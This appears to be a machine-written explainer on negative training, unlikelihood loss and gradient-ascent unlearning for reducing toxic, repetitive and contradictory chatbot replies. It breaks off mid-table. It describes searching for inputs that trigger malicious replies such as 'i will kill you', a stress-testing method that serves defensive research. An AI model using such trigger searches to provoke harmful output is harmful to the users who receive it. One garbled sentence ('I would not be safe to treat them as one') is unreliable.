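# Unlikelihood training on toxic examples and gradient-ascent unlearning

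## What does it mean to train a language model on what not to say?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Developers train one on large amounts of human writing, adjusting it until that writing becomes probable. To train it on what not to say, they collect examples of unwanted output, such as an insult in reply to a polite question, and adjust the model in the opposite direction to make them less probable. An unwanted text, or an unwanted reply to a given prompt, is called a negative example.

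In 2019, dialogue researchers began training models to lower the probability of chosen texts, because their chatbots insulted people and contradicted or repeated themselves. Around 2022, researchers in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget part of its training data, began doing the same with a method called gradient ascent.

### Predicting the next token

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the calculation with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network first produces a raw score, called a logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises the number e to the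 power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These add up to one, so a word can gain probability only if other words lose some. To write text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Ordinary training, or likelihood training, applies the same next-word prediction to existing text. Suppose the next word in the training data is "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44. The loss, which training reduces, is -log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next and the logarithm is natural. For "all" the loss is 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.5, because the model gave "that" a lower probability. The training program then uses gradient descent, shifting the model's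 parameters (its internal numbers) slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to the next word. Each step pushes the logit of the correct word up, here with a strength of 1 - 0.44 = 0.56, and pushes every other word's logit down with a strength equal to that word's probability. Pretraining consists of very many such steps over an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning is a further round on a smaller, more specific one.

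Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability the model gives the whole text, adjusted for length by taking the nth root for a text of n tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after it. Together they have probability 0.34, so their perplexity is the square root of 1/0.34, or about 1.7. A model that gave four words equal probability at every step would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a sharp rise on ordinary text after further training suggests that the training damaged the model. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

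### Why chatbots answer abuse with abuse

A chatbot uses next-token prediction to continue a dialogue with the next reply. Large collections of conversations come mostly from the internet. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) starts from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit and then fine-tuned on politer material. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) observes that people on such sites very commonly respond to toxic statements with toxic replies. A model that predicts Reddit conversations well will therefore predict insults in reply to insults.

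Toxic text, roughly, is text that is rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer meant it to be. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) gave a similar definition to the crowdworkers who labelled 2,000 Reddit threads for *Just Say No*. People disagree about what fits the definition. Five workers judged each comment, and their agreement on offensiveness was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most studies of toxicity rely on labels like these or on classifiers trained on them, so a reported percentage of "safe" replies usually depends on such judgments.

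With those labels Baheti and colleagues could look at how people and machines respond to offensive comments. Human repliers agreed with the offensive comment in 42% of cases, and with a safe comment in only 13%. The likely reason, they suggest, is that people who disagree with an offensive remark tend to stay out of the thread. DialoGPT, a dialogue model built from Reddit threads, and OpenAI's GPT-3 showed a weaker form of the same habit: both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Agreement of this sort needs no swear words. The makers of DialoGPT had removed threads containing offensive phrases before training, and only about 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, against 40% for GPT-3. It still produced 179 offensive replies in the 2,000 threads. (GPT-3 produced 389, but the two models differ in size and in much else, so one cannot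 credit the whole gap to the filtering.)

Even a model trained on polite conversations can produce malicious replies. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, trained small dialogue models on data that included technical-support chats, in which one person patiently helps another with a computer problem. For some inputs, the models gave malicious sentences as high a probability as ordinary replies. He and Glass searched for inputs that would elicit such sentences, so their result shows what the models could produce but gives little evidence of how often users would have seen it. Some users of public chatbots also search for such inputs. Within 16 hours of its launch in 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay had begun posting racial slurs and personal attacks and had gone offline. Jurafsky and Martin note that some users seem to have taught it to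 do so on purpose.

Suppose annotators mark the bad replies from a chatbot. Likelihood training has no way to use the marks because, as Adolphs and colleagues point out, it treats all of its data as positive examples. Say the annotators mark "nothing" as a rude ending to "So long and thanks for nothing". If the developer puts the sentence into the training data, minimizing the loss -log p makes "nothing" more probable. If the developer leaves the sentence out, the loss contains no term for it, and "nothing" keeps whatever probability it has picked up from similar text, except that training on other endings pushes it down a little. The strength of that push depends only on how probable the word already is, so a rude word gets the same push as a harmless one with the same probability.

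### The choices around 2020

A developer with a rude chatbot had five main options at this time. The first was to filter the training data, removing replies that a toxicity classifier flagged, or everything by authors it flagged. The second was to label each training example with a control token meaning "safe" or "unsafe", then always supply the "safe" token once the chatbot was in use. The third was to replace the bad replies in the data with harmless ones, so that abusive messages were followed by mild answers. The fourth was to leave the model unchanged and screen the conversation with a separate classifier, substituting a stock response when it detected something unsafe. The fifth was to change the loss so that training lowered the probability of the bad replies.

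Xu and colleagues compared filtering, control tokens, replacement and screening. They scored every chatbot on both how safe and how engaging it was, because a chatbot that answers every message by saying it doesn't know how to respond will never offend anyone, but nobody will want to talk to it.

Training against bad replies is the only one of these options that uses the bad replies to teach the model what to avoid. Two versions appeared in 2019. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, lowered the log-probability of malicious replies directly, while Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a different penalty, the unlikelihood loss, to reduce repetitive text. Using bad examples has since become routine. Developers of current large models usually finish by having people label one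 of two possible continuations as accepted and the other as rejected, then training the model towards the accepted one.

### Machine unlearning, and how its aim differs

Machine unlearning began with a legal concern. European data-protection law gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, and many machine-learning researchers take that right to cover models trained on the data too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether the law reaches that far is still an open question. A company can't find and delete one person's posts inside a model the way it can delete a row from a database, because no identifiable part of the model holds them.

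The field therefore defines success by comparison. Let D be all the training data, and let S be the forget set, the part that the model should forget. A company with a model trained on D could train a new one from scratch on D without S, and S would then have no influence on the new model. Machine unlearning tries to turn the old model into one that behaves like the new one, without retraining from scratch. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) takes a formal definition from earlier work. It requires that, for any set of models, the probability that retraining produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning does, plus δ, and that the same holds with retraining and unlearning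 swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, no test on the finished model could tell unlearning from retraining. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), methods with an exact guarantee are too demanding to use at the scale of large language models, so practitioners approximate. They usually also specify a retain set, the text on which the model should perform as it did before.

Detoxification, by contrast, aims for a model that does not produce certain text. Suppose a forum user asks for their posts to be deleted, and one of them contains a common insult. A model retrained without those posts will still produce the insult, because thousands of other people wrote it too. An unlearning method that leaves the insult's probability almost unchanged therefore succeeds by the definition above, but it does nothing to make the chatbot polite. Triantafillou and colleagues add that examples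 with no distinctive influence on the model require no unlearning.

An output filter can stop a chatbot from ever showing the insult to a user, but it leaves everything the model learned from the deleted posts in its parameters. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes information out of the model, from suppression, which keeps it out of the output, and argue that neither guarantees the other. They write that an image model might still draw something that looks like Spiderman even if every copyrighted picture of him were taken out of its training data.

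Researchers now speak of "unlearning" toxic language and dangerous knowledge as well as personal data, which has blurred the term's meaning. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of the whole behaviour those examples represent. The target for unlearning is then a model that never trained on any instance of that behaviour.

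That brings unlearning nearer to detoxification, but I would not be safe to treat them as one.

A chatbot trained without any abusive language may handle it badly. Xu and colleagues warn that such a model can end up repeating a user's offensive language, because it often copies words from the message it is answering. A practical problem for unlearning is that outsiders rarely know what a large model's training data contained, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that the forget sets in current research may not have been part of it. The goal of making a model behave "as if it had never seen the data" then loses its exact meaning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states a looser goal for such models, that they should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else.

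### Two objectives

Whatever the aim, the developer needs a formula whose value training can reduce. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to a token it should not produce, given the text before that token.

The first objective, used in both negative training and gradient-ascent unlearning, is to minimise log p on the unwanted text. The ordinary loss is -log p, so this means increasing the loss on that text. Gradient ascent gets its name from moving up the slope of the loss, where ordinary training moves down.

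The second objective is to minimise the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p). Here 1 - p is the probability that the model produces any token other than the unwanted one, so minimising the loss is the same as raising the log-probability of avoiding that token.

If the model gives "nothing" a probability of 0.2 after "So long and thanks for", log p is -1.61 and -log(1 - p) is 0.22. Both numbers fall when p falls. For a reply of several tokens, each objective is the sum of its values for the individual tokens. He and Glass combine their objective with the ordinary loss on good text, using a weight to balance the two, and Welleck and colleagues do the same with theirs.

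## How did negative training teach a chatbot to avoid malicious replies in 2019?

He and Glass developed negative training to remedy the malicious replies they had found in dialogue models in 2018. The method searches for such replies and fine-tunes the model to make them less probable. They released it in March 2019 and presented the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. They compare the method to how parents teach a child the word "hate". The child hears sentences like "I love apples but I hate bananas", and the parents also explain that it is rude to tell someone "I hate you".

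### How polite conversations produced threats

The 2018 experiments used three collections of dialogue: Ubuntu, technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system; Switchboard, recorded telephone conversations on assigned topics; and OpenSubtitles, dialogue from films. He and Glass wrote a list of 1,000 malicious sentences, such as "shut up" and "i will kill you", and used a search program to look for an input that would make each model likely to reply with each sentence.

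A malicious sentence counted as a hit if the model gave its words a high enough probability after the input that the search had found. The threshold was the average log-probability per word that the model gave to real human replies. Under the looser criterion, the malicious sentence's average had to exceed the threshold. Under the stricter one, each word's log-probability had to exceed it, so common words could not make up for one very improbable insult.

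On the Ubuntu model, 57.7% of the sentences were hits by the looser criterion and 16.7% by the stricter one. The figures were 20.8% and 0.1% on Switchboard, and 73.5% and 29.4% on OpenSubtitles. Many of the inputs were gibberish that no user would type, but 10.2% of the sentences still met the stricter criterion on Ubuntu when the search was limited to inputs about as plausible as real ones.

These criteria apply to sampling, in which the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable word, the search found no malicious replies from the Ubuntu or Switchboard models. Greedy decoding is safer, but it makes the chatbot repeat the same few replies.

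More than 70% of the Ubuntu hits (by the strict criterion, with plausible inputs) appeared nowhere in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. A model could arrive at "I will kill you", for example, because Ubuntu users often talk about killing a process (forcing a program to stop), and one of them joked that someone's mother might kill him for wiping her copy of Windows. The model generalised from such sentences, as it should, but training had taught it only "what to say" and not, as He and Glass put it, "what not to say".

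Even a reply that counts as a hit is unlikely to be produced. For the Ubuntu model in the 2019 experiments, the threshold is a probability of about 1.7% per word, which is one divided by the model's perplexity of 59.49. "I hate you" has four tokens, counting the end-of-sentence marker, so if each token has exactly the threshold probability, the whole reply has a probability of about one in 12.5 million. A typical polite reply of the same length is about as unlikely, because there are so many possible replies. The hit rate therefore measures how many of the listed insults are at least about as likely as a typical real reply after some input.

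### The training loop

Negative training starts from a finished model and a list of malicious replies, and works through the list as follows:

1. Take a malicious reply and search for an input that triggers it.
2. If the reply is a hit, adjust the parameters slightly to lower log P(malicious reply | input).
3. Take an ordinary exchange from the training data and do an ordinary training step on it, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda).
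4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reply no longer meets the hit criterion, then go on to the next one.

He and Glass went through the list 20 times. They ran the search again on every pass, because a model that no longer gives an insult after one input may still give it after another. They added the third step after early trials showed that the model's original performance dropped without it. They set λ to 0.1 for Ubuntu and to 1 for the other two collections.

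If θ stands for the model's parameters and α for the size of a step, the two updates are:

θ ← θ - α ∇log P(malicious reply | trigger input)

θ ← θ + α λ ∇log P(real reply | real input)

The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Since the ordinary loss is -log P, the first update is gradient ascent on that loss and the second is gradient descent.

### Deriving the update from expected risk

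He and Glass derive the first update from a goal that sounds more modest, which is to minimise the expected risk of a bad reply. Let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a bad reply to the input x, and 0 otherwise. For a single input, the risk is the total probability of all the bad replies:

R = Σ P(y | x) c(x, y), summing over every possible reply y

To reduce R by gradient descent, one needs its gradient. For any probability P, calculus gives ∇P = P ∇log P, so

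∇R = Σ P(y | x) c(x, y) ∇log P(y | x)

Each term now includes the factor P(y | x), so the sum is an average over the replies the model would produce. A program can estimate it by sampling a reply, checking whether it is bad and, if so, taking a step that lowers log P. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions, uses the same method.

The training loop for malicious replies, however, takes each reply from the list instead of sampling it from the model. It uses every reply, however low its probability, and so drops the factor P(y | x). Consider a reply of a single word with probability p. Minimising the risk pushes the word's logit down with a strength of p(1 - p), while lowering log p pushes it down with a strength of 1 - p. At p = 0.5 the two strengths are 0.25 and 0.5. At p = 0.01 they are about 0.01 and 0.99. The loop therefore pushes at nearly full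 strength against a reply that the model hardly ever gives, whereas minimising the risk would barely push against it.

The change is practical, because waiting for the model to sample "i hate you" could take millions of replies. But the expected-risk argument then supports only the direction of the update, so something else has to limit its size. Negative training uses the hit criterion for this. The training loop skips a reply once one of its words (or, under the looser criterion, their average) has dropped below the probability threshold.

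### Hit rates before and after

For the 2019 experiments, He and Glass again used the Ubuntu, Switchboard and OpenSubtitles datasets. Their models were LSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence one word at a time and were common before Transformers replaced them. Each model had one hidden layer of 600 units.

The researchers wrote 500 malicious sentences for training and another 500 for testing. No sentence was on both lists, but many were similar. For example, the training list had "you are stupid" and the test list had "you are so stupid". To find out whether more examples would help, the researchers used a separate model to paraphrase the training sentences, which extended the list to 1,000 and then to 2,500. The paraphrases varied in quality, and one changed "i will kill" to "i 'll kill myself".

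The table gives the share of the 500 test sentences that were hits, with the model's perplexity on ordinary dialogue in brackets. The hit rates use the strict criterion for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and the looser one for Switchboard, where very few sentences met the strict criterion.

| Collection | Before | 500 training sentences | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 12.6% (59.49) | 2% (60.42) | 1.4% (60.72) | 0% (62.11) |
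| Switchboard | 27.6% (42.81) | 13.4% (42.91) | 5% (42.96) | 2.6% (43.51) |
| OpenSubtitles | 36.6% (70.81) | 12.2% (77.90) | 7% (68.77) | 6% (74.07) |

On Ubuntu, training on the original 500 sentences cut the hit rate on unseen sentences from 12.6% to 2%, while perplexity rose by less than 2%. With paraphrases bringing the training set to 2,500 sentences, the search found no hits, and perplexity rose by about 4%. The paraphrases mattered more on Switchboard, where training on 500 sentences only halved the hit rate on unseen ones.

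The OpenSubtitles results are weaker. With 500 sentences, negative training left the hit rate on the training list at 5.8% and raised perplexity by 10%, although He and Glass write that it brought the hit rate below 5% on all three collections with little or no increase in perplexity. Perplexity fell below its starting value with 1,000 sentences and rose again with 2,500. He and Glass report one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. One likely reason the hit rate stayed higher is that the ordinary training steps used film dialogue, which contains many insults and threats, and so would have taught the model some of the language that the negative steps were suppressing.

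Negative training changed the models little outside these provoked cases. When He and Glass searched for a model's ten most probable replies before and after the training, more than 90% were the same.

### Why "i" and "you" became improbable

The first side effect He and Glass found was that frequent words in the malicious list sometimes became improbable in ordinary dialogue too. Most of the malicious sentences contain "you", "i" or "are", so a pass through the list lowers the probability of "hate" a few times and that of "you" hundreds of times. These reductions can carry over to polite sentences because the model uses the same parameters for both. The problem was worst when λ was small, because the ordinary training steps then did less to restore the words' probabilities.

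Their fix, frequent word avoiding, switches off the negative gradient for seven tokens: "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end-of-sentence marker. Take "i hate you" as the reply to some input x. Its log-probability is the sum of four terms:

log P(i | x) + log P(hate | x, i) + log P(you | x, i hate) + log P(end | x, i hate you)

With the fix, the negative step lowers only the second of the four terms instead of all four. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.6, giving the whole reply a probability of 0.0012. If training cuts the probability of "hate" to 0.002, the reply becomes ten times less probable. The step does not directly penalize "i" as a first word, which the chatbot needs for "i don't know" and many other replies. The sentence also no longer counts as a hit, because 0.002 is below the Ubuntu threshold of 0.017.

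Frequent word avoiding is a crude fix, because it spares a fixed list of common words and penalises all the others, whether or not they make the reply malicious. One of the Ubuntu targets was "no one will help you". The method spares "you" and the end marker but penalises "no", "one", "will" and "help", all of which a technical-support chatbot needs for ordinary replies. He and Glass saw this problem. When they plotted the probabilities word by word on OpenSubtitles, almost every word of the malicious sentences had lost probability, especially without the fix. They write that training against "i shall take my revenge" would ideally penalise only "take my revenge", and they leave open whether negative training can teach a model manners. Later unlearning methods choose the tokens to penalise more carefully.

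### Boring replies and the sentence that wouldn't end

He and Glass also used negative training to reduce dull replies. With greedy decoding, their Switchboard model gave the same reply to 37.4% of test inputs. This version of the loop needs no list or search. The model replies to inputs from its training data, and any reply that makes up more than a set share of its recent output, such as 1%, becomes a negative example. Because the model has just produced the reply, this version follows the expected-risk derivation more closely.

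At first the models produced rambling replies, one of which included the words "real valid deterrent crime crime yeah". Every negative example ends with the end-of-sentence marker, so each negative step made the marker less probable, until the models could no longer end their replies properly. Removing the penalty on the marker entirely made replies extremely short, probably because training lowered the probability of the other words in a reply and some of that probability shifted to the marker, which can come next at any point. In the end, He and Glass gave the marker a tenth of the normal penalty.

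With that adjustment, the most frequent reply fell from 37.4% to 9.8% of output on Switchboard and from 20% to 0.6% on OpenSubtitles. Perplexity rose from 42.81 to 44.32 on Switchboard and from 70.81 to 75.71 on OpenSubtitles, and some of the new replies had nothing to do with the input. Four people compared replies from before and after negative training in 300 cases per dataset, with ties allowed. They preferred the negatively trained model in 36.4% of cases and the original in 18.3% on Switchboard, compared with 21.3% and 14.0% on Ubuntu and 22.6% and 19.0% on OpenSubtitles. The OpenSubtitles difference, about 68 cases to 57, could easily be due to chance.

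*Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2022) found much more damage when it tested the frequent-reply version on Transformer models, the architecture behind current language models. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, greedy decoding produced replies that opened with a short stock phrase and continued with long, incoherent text. Their overlap with real human replies, measured by BLEU-4, fell from 0.395 to 0.183. He and Glass had found no such fall in their models. Human judges rated a rival method's replies more fluent in 91.3% of comparisons and less fluent in 0.7%.

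Li and colleagues had designed the rival method, so they had less reason to optimize negative training. They report using the recommended threshold and weight but do not mention reducing the penalty on the end-of-sentence marker, and their examples look very similar to the failure this reduction was meant to prevent. When they switched to beam search, which compares several candidate replies, and added a length penalty, the fall was much smaller, from 0.372 to 0.334. I take their result as evidence that the method is fragile and depends on details of decoding and token weighting. It is little evidence about malicious replies, which they did not test.

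### What small models and short lists leave untested

The 2019 models were small even for their time, and the largest of the three collections had 5 million sentences. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019), from November of that year, described negative training as close to its own work with the unlikelihood loss. Its experiments started from a Transformer already trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples. The training data for such a model contains far more ways of insulting people, and the model has more general ability to lose. The LSTM experiments can't show whether 500 short sentences would be enough to change its behaviour, or how much of that ability it would lose.

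The lists also limit the result because all 1,000 sentences were short and openly hostile, and the test sentences resembled the training ones. The Ubuntu result therefore shows that the effect spreads from one phrasing of an insult to another. Harder tests would include insults with a different vocabulary, sarcastic insults, and replies such as "yes, exactly" to a racist remark. A list of forbidden sentences would not include "yes, exactly", because those words are harmless after almost any other message.

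The human judges compared only the models trained against boring replies, and He and Glass did not report how often a model produced something malicious in normal conversation, before or after training, so it is also unclear what a user would have noticed. The 0% on Ubuntu means that the same search that supplied the training inputs found no input that triggered any of the 500 sentences. He and Glass note that a more thorough search finds slightly more hits.

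## How does the unlikelihood loss work, and what was it built for?

Welleck and colleagues built the unlikelihood loss to stop language models repeating themselves. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* was released in August 2019, five months after He and Glass's negative training, and presented in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It cites negative training as one of the same family of methods, which raise a model's scores for true examples and lower them for negative ones. In November 2019, five of the six researchers joined Margaret Li and Y-Lan Boureau in extending the loss to replies labelled as bad. Neither group trained on toxic text.

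### Why language models repeat themselves

Welleck and colleagues gave an ordinary language model the start of a Wikipedia sentence about a song with passages in French and Spanish. The model added Italian, then more Spanish, and then wrote "Portuguese" again and again. With greedy decoding, 43% of the phrases in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also favored repeating single words. Its most probable next word was already among the previous 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the word a human had actually written next. Since human writers also reuse words this often, a good remedy can't simply forbid repetition.

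Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition mainly to likelihood training, for two reasons. First, likelihood training adjusts the probabilities of all words and depends little on which one ranks first, but greedy decoding uses only the top word. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.30 and a repeated word 0.31 has a fairly low loss but still outputs the repeated word. Second, likelihood training always supplies human writing as the preceding text, whereas a model in use has to continue its own, so its mistakes accumulate. Their main evidence is that a different loss reduces repetition. That makes the diagnosis plausible, but the new loss could reduce repetition without removing its original cause.

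Earlier remedies changed the decoding method but not the model's own probabilities. Nucleus sampling picks the next word at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Beam blocking forbids any phrase that the text already contains, including phrases a human writer would repeat.

### Penalising tokens at each step

The token-level form of the loss adds a penalty to every step of ordinary training. At each position in a training text, the program draws up a list of negative candidates, which are tokens that should not come next. The loss for that position is

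-log p(true next token) - α Σ log(1 - p(c)), summing over every negative candidate c

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss, and the second is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by α (alpha). When α is zero, only the likelihood loss remains.

For repetition, the candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the true next one. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the candidates when the model has to predict "mat" are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.3, "cat" 0.2, "the" 0.05, and "sat" and "on" 0.01 each, the ordinary loss is 1.20. The penalties are 0.22 for "cat", 0.05 for "the" and 0.01 for each of the others, so with α at 1 the total is about 1.50. Most of the penalty comes from "cat", the most likely wrong repeat, and very little from words the model was unlikely to produce anyway.

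One step earlier, when the true next word is the second "the", the program removes "the" from the list of candidates. This allows repetition where the human writer repeated a word. The method also makes common words less probable in general, because they appear so often in the preceding text. Welleck and colleagues wanted this effect too, since their ordinary model overused common words. The program takes the candidates from the training text, so nobody has to label anything.

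### Penalising the model's own repetitions

The token-level penalty still applies only to text that people wrote. A model that has just written "Portuguese" six times is in a situation that its training data hardly ever contained. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level form, which they used for fine-tuning:

1. Give the model the first 50 words of a passage and let it write the next 100 by greedy decoding.
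2. Mark every word that belongs to a phrase the continuation has already used.
3. Apply the penalty -log(1 - p) to each marked word.

If the model writes "We're going to crash" three times, the loss penalizes the second and third occurrences as negative candidates, but not the first. These were the model's most probable words when it generated them, so the penalty always applies to text it would produce. Half of the fine-tuning steps used this penalty, and the other half used the loss from the model's earlier training, which was either the ordinary loss or the token-level one.

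In one variation, the researchers penalised words picked at random from the continuation, whether or not they were repeats. Penalising 10% of the words cut repetition in greedy text from 42.9% to 25.3%, while penalising actual repeats cut it to 13.0%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from generally lowering the probability of the words the model uses most. Penalising a random 90% of the words left repetition at 43.4% and halved the number of different words the model used, so the loss needs well-chosen negative candidates to work properly.

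### How much repetition fell

The main experiments used a 16-layer Transformer and a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Repetition was measured as the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate another in the same continuation. A 100-word continuation contains 97 such sequences, so a score of 44% means about 43 duplicates. The table gives test results for greedy decoding and beam search with ten candidates.

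| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

Sequence-level fine-tuning reduced repetition more than token-level training did, and it took only 1,500 steps, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training. Welleck and colleagues report a reduction of up to 97%. That figure compares greedy decoding before unlikelihood training with beam search after it, but using beam search both times also gives 97%. Using greedy decoding both times gives 87%.

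Token-level training raised perplexity by 5%. Sequence-level fine-tuning of the ordinary model lowered perplexity slightly, perhaps because half the steps were further likelihood training.

The cost looks larger on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already trained on a wide range of text. Before any fine-tuning its perplexity on the Wikipedia articles was 20.75. Ordinary fine-tuning on them brought this down to 15.82 and left repetition at 46.0%. Sequence-level unlikelihood cut repetition to 4.2%, with a perplexity of 18.49. Welleck and colleagues write that the method maintained the quality of the model, which is true in comparison with the original GPT-2. Compared with the ordinary fine-tuned version, perplexity was 17% higher. (The unlikelihood model spent half of its steps on the penalty, so it may simply have had less practice at predicting Wikipedia.)

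Human judges then compared pairs of continuations and picked the more natural one. Crowdworkers chose the model trained with both forms over the ordinary model in 41 of 50 comparisons. They also chose it over the ordinary model with nucleus sampling, by 47 to 33, and with beam blocking, by 50 to 34, but neither margin is statistically significant. A small group of language researchers, who did not know which model had written which continuation, preferred it by 30 to 6 and 25 to 9 in the same two comparisons, and both margins are significant. The claim that unlikelihood training beats these decoding methods rests mainly on the researchers' 70 judgments.

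The choice of crowdworkers may also have favoured the method. Workers' answers counted only if they could pick out a human continuation shown beside one from the ordinary model with greedy decoding, which selected people who notice the fault the new loss was designed to remove. They still preferred human text to the best model's by 46 to 26.

### From repeated words to labelled replies

Li and colleagues, in *Don't Say That!*, turned the penalty into a general tool by letting the developer choose four things: the preceding text, the reply to penalise, the tokens in it that count as negative candidates, and a scale β (beta) for each token. The unlikelihood loss for a reply becomes

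-Σ β(c) log(1 - p(c)), summing over the negative candidates at every position

and training minimises the ordinary loss plus α times this sum. Repetition is then one setting among many.

Li and colleagues' most important change was to take the bad examples from a labelled collection. The developer needs a set of good replies and a set of bad replies, each with the conversation that came before it. Good replies get ordinary likelihood training. In a bad reply, every token becomes a negative candidate with a scale of 1. The formula does not depend on what is wrong with the reply, so a developer could replace the label "contradiction" with "toxic" and train in the same way. Li and colleagues, however, suggested a different next step, correcting errors in causal and common-sense reasoning.

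The penalty is computed for each token and then summed, which can make it much stronger than a penalty on the whole reply. In the earlier example, the four tokens of "i hate you" had probabilities of 0.2, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.6, so the whole reply had a probability of 0.0012. If p in -log(1 - p) were that probability, the loss would also be about 0.0012, and training would have almost nothing to reduce. Summing the token losses instead gives 0.22 + 0.02 + 0.69 + 0.92, or about 1.85.

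The drawback is that most of the penalty comes from "you" and the end marker. "Hate" contributes only about 1% because the model already gives it a low probability. Lowering the probability of "you" after "i hate" makes the insult less likely, but it risks the side effect that led He and Glass to exempt common words. Li and colleagues made no such exemption and relied on the ordinary training on good replies to preserve the probabilities of common words.

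### The contradiction experiment

A chatbot may say it has a dog and, two messages later, that it has never owned a pet. To train against such contradictions, Li and colleagues used Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs from conversations between people playing invented characters. Crowdworkers had tagged each sentence with the facts it expresses, and the collection's creators used these tags to label whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their Reddit-trained Transformer on 110,000 contradictions as examples of bad replies and about 310,000 neutral or consistent pairs as examples of good ones.

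The test measured the perplexity of each kind of reply, which should be high for contradictions and low for the rest. It also paired each good reply with a contradiction and counted how often the model gave the good one the lower perplexity. The last row shows perplexity on ConvAI2, a set of ordinary conversations.

| Kind of reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Chosen over a contradiction, before | After |
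|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | | |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Consistent, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Consistent, matched by facts alone | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 | | |

Before the training, the model gave contradictions a much lower perplexity than neutral replies. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened because a contradiction usually reuses most of the words in the sentence it contradicts, and the model could not tell whether the two were consistent. After the training, the perplexity of contradictions was about 20 times higher, which at these averages makes a five-token reply about three million times less probable. The perplexity of ordinary dialogue rose by only about 4%. The largest side effect was on consistent replies that the researchers had matched by their facts alone. The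 perplexity of these replies rose by half, even though such pairs were among the good examples.

Two of the published examples suggest that the model learned to use context rather than just avoid certain sentences. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said they did. A chatbot would need the same sensitivity to context to avoid agreeing with a racist remark while still agreeing with other things. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, but the selection results also support this interpretation.

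The effect was much weaker in full conversations, where the contradictory replies conflicted with earlier dialogue or the character's description. The perplexity of these replies rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. The model chose neutral replies over contradictory ones in 69.8% of cases, up from 36.8%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose from 11.4 to 11.8.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The unlikelihood model trained on both the good and the bad pairs, the baseline trained on neither, and Li and colleagues did not report a model trained on the good pairs alone. Such a model would probably have chosen more of the good replies than the baseline did, but it is much less likely that good examples alone could have raised the perplexity of contradictions twentyfold. The tests also used replies that the researchers supplied, so they do not measure how often the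 chatbot contradicted itself when it wrote its own.

### What a larger alpha costs

Li and colleagues varied α systematically in a separate experiment on vocabulary. Chatbots overuse common words. The researchers defined the frequent words as those that make up the top 40% of human usage in ConvAI2. In the ordinary model's replies, the same words made up 49.1%. The loss penalised a word whenever the model had recently been using it more than people do, with a scale of

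β = p(model) × log(p(model) / p(human))

where each p is the word's share of all the words used.

| α | Perplexity | F1 | Frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 11.4 | .199 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 11.4 | .200 | 48.3% |
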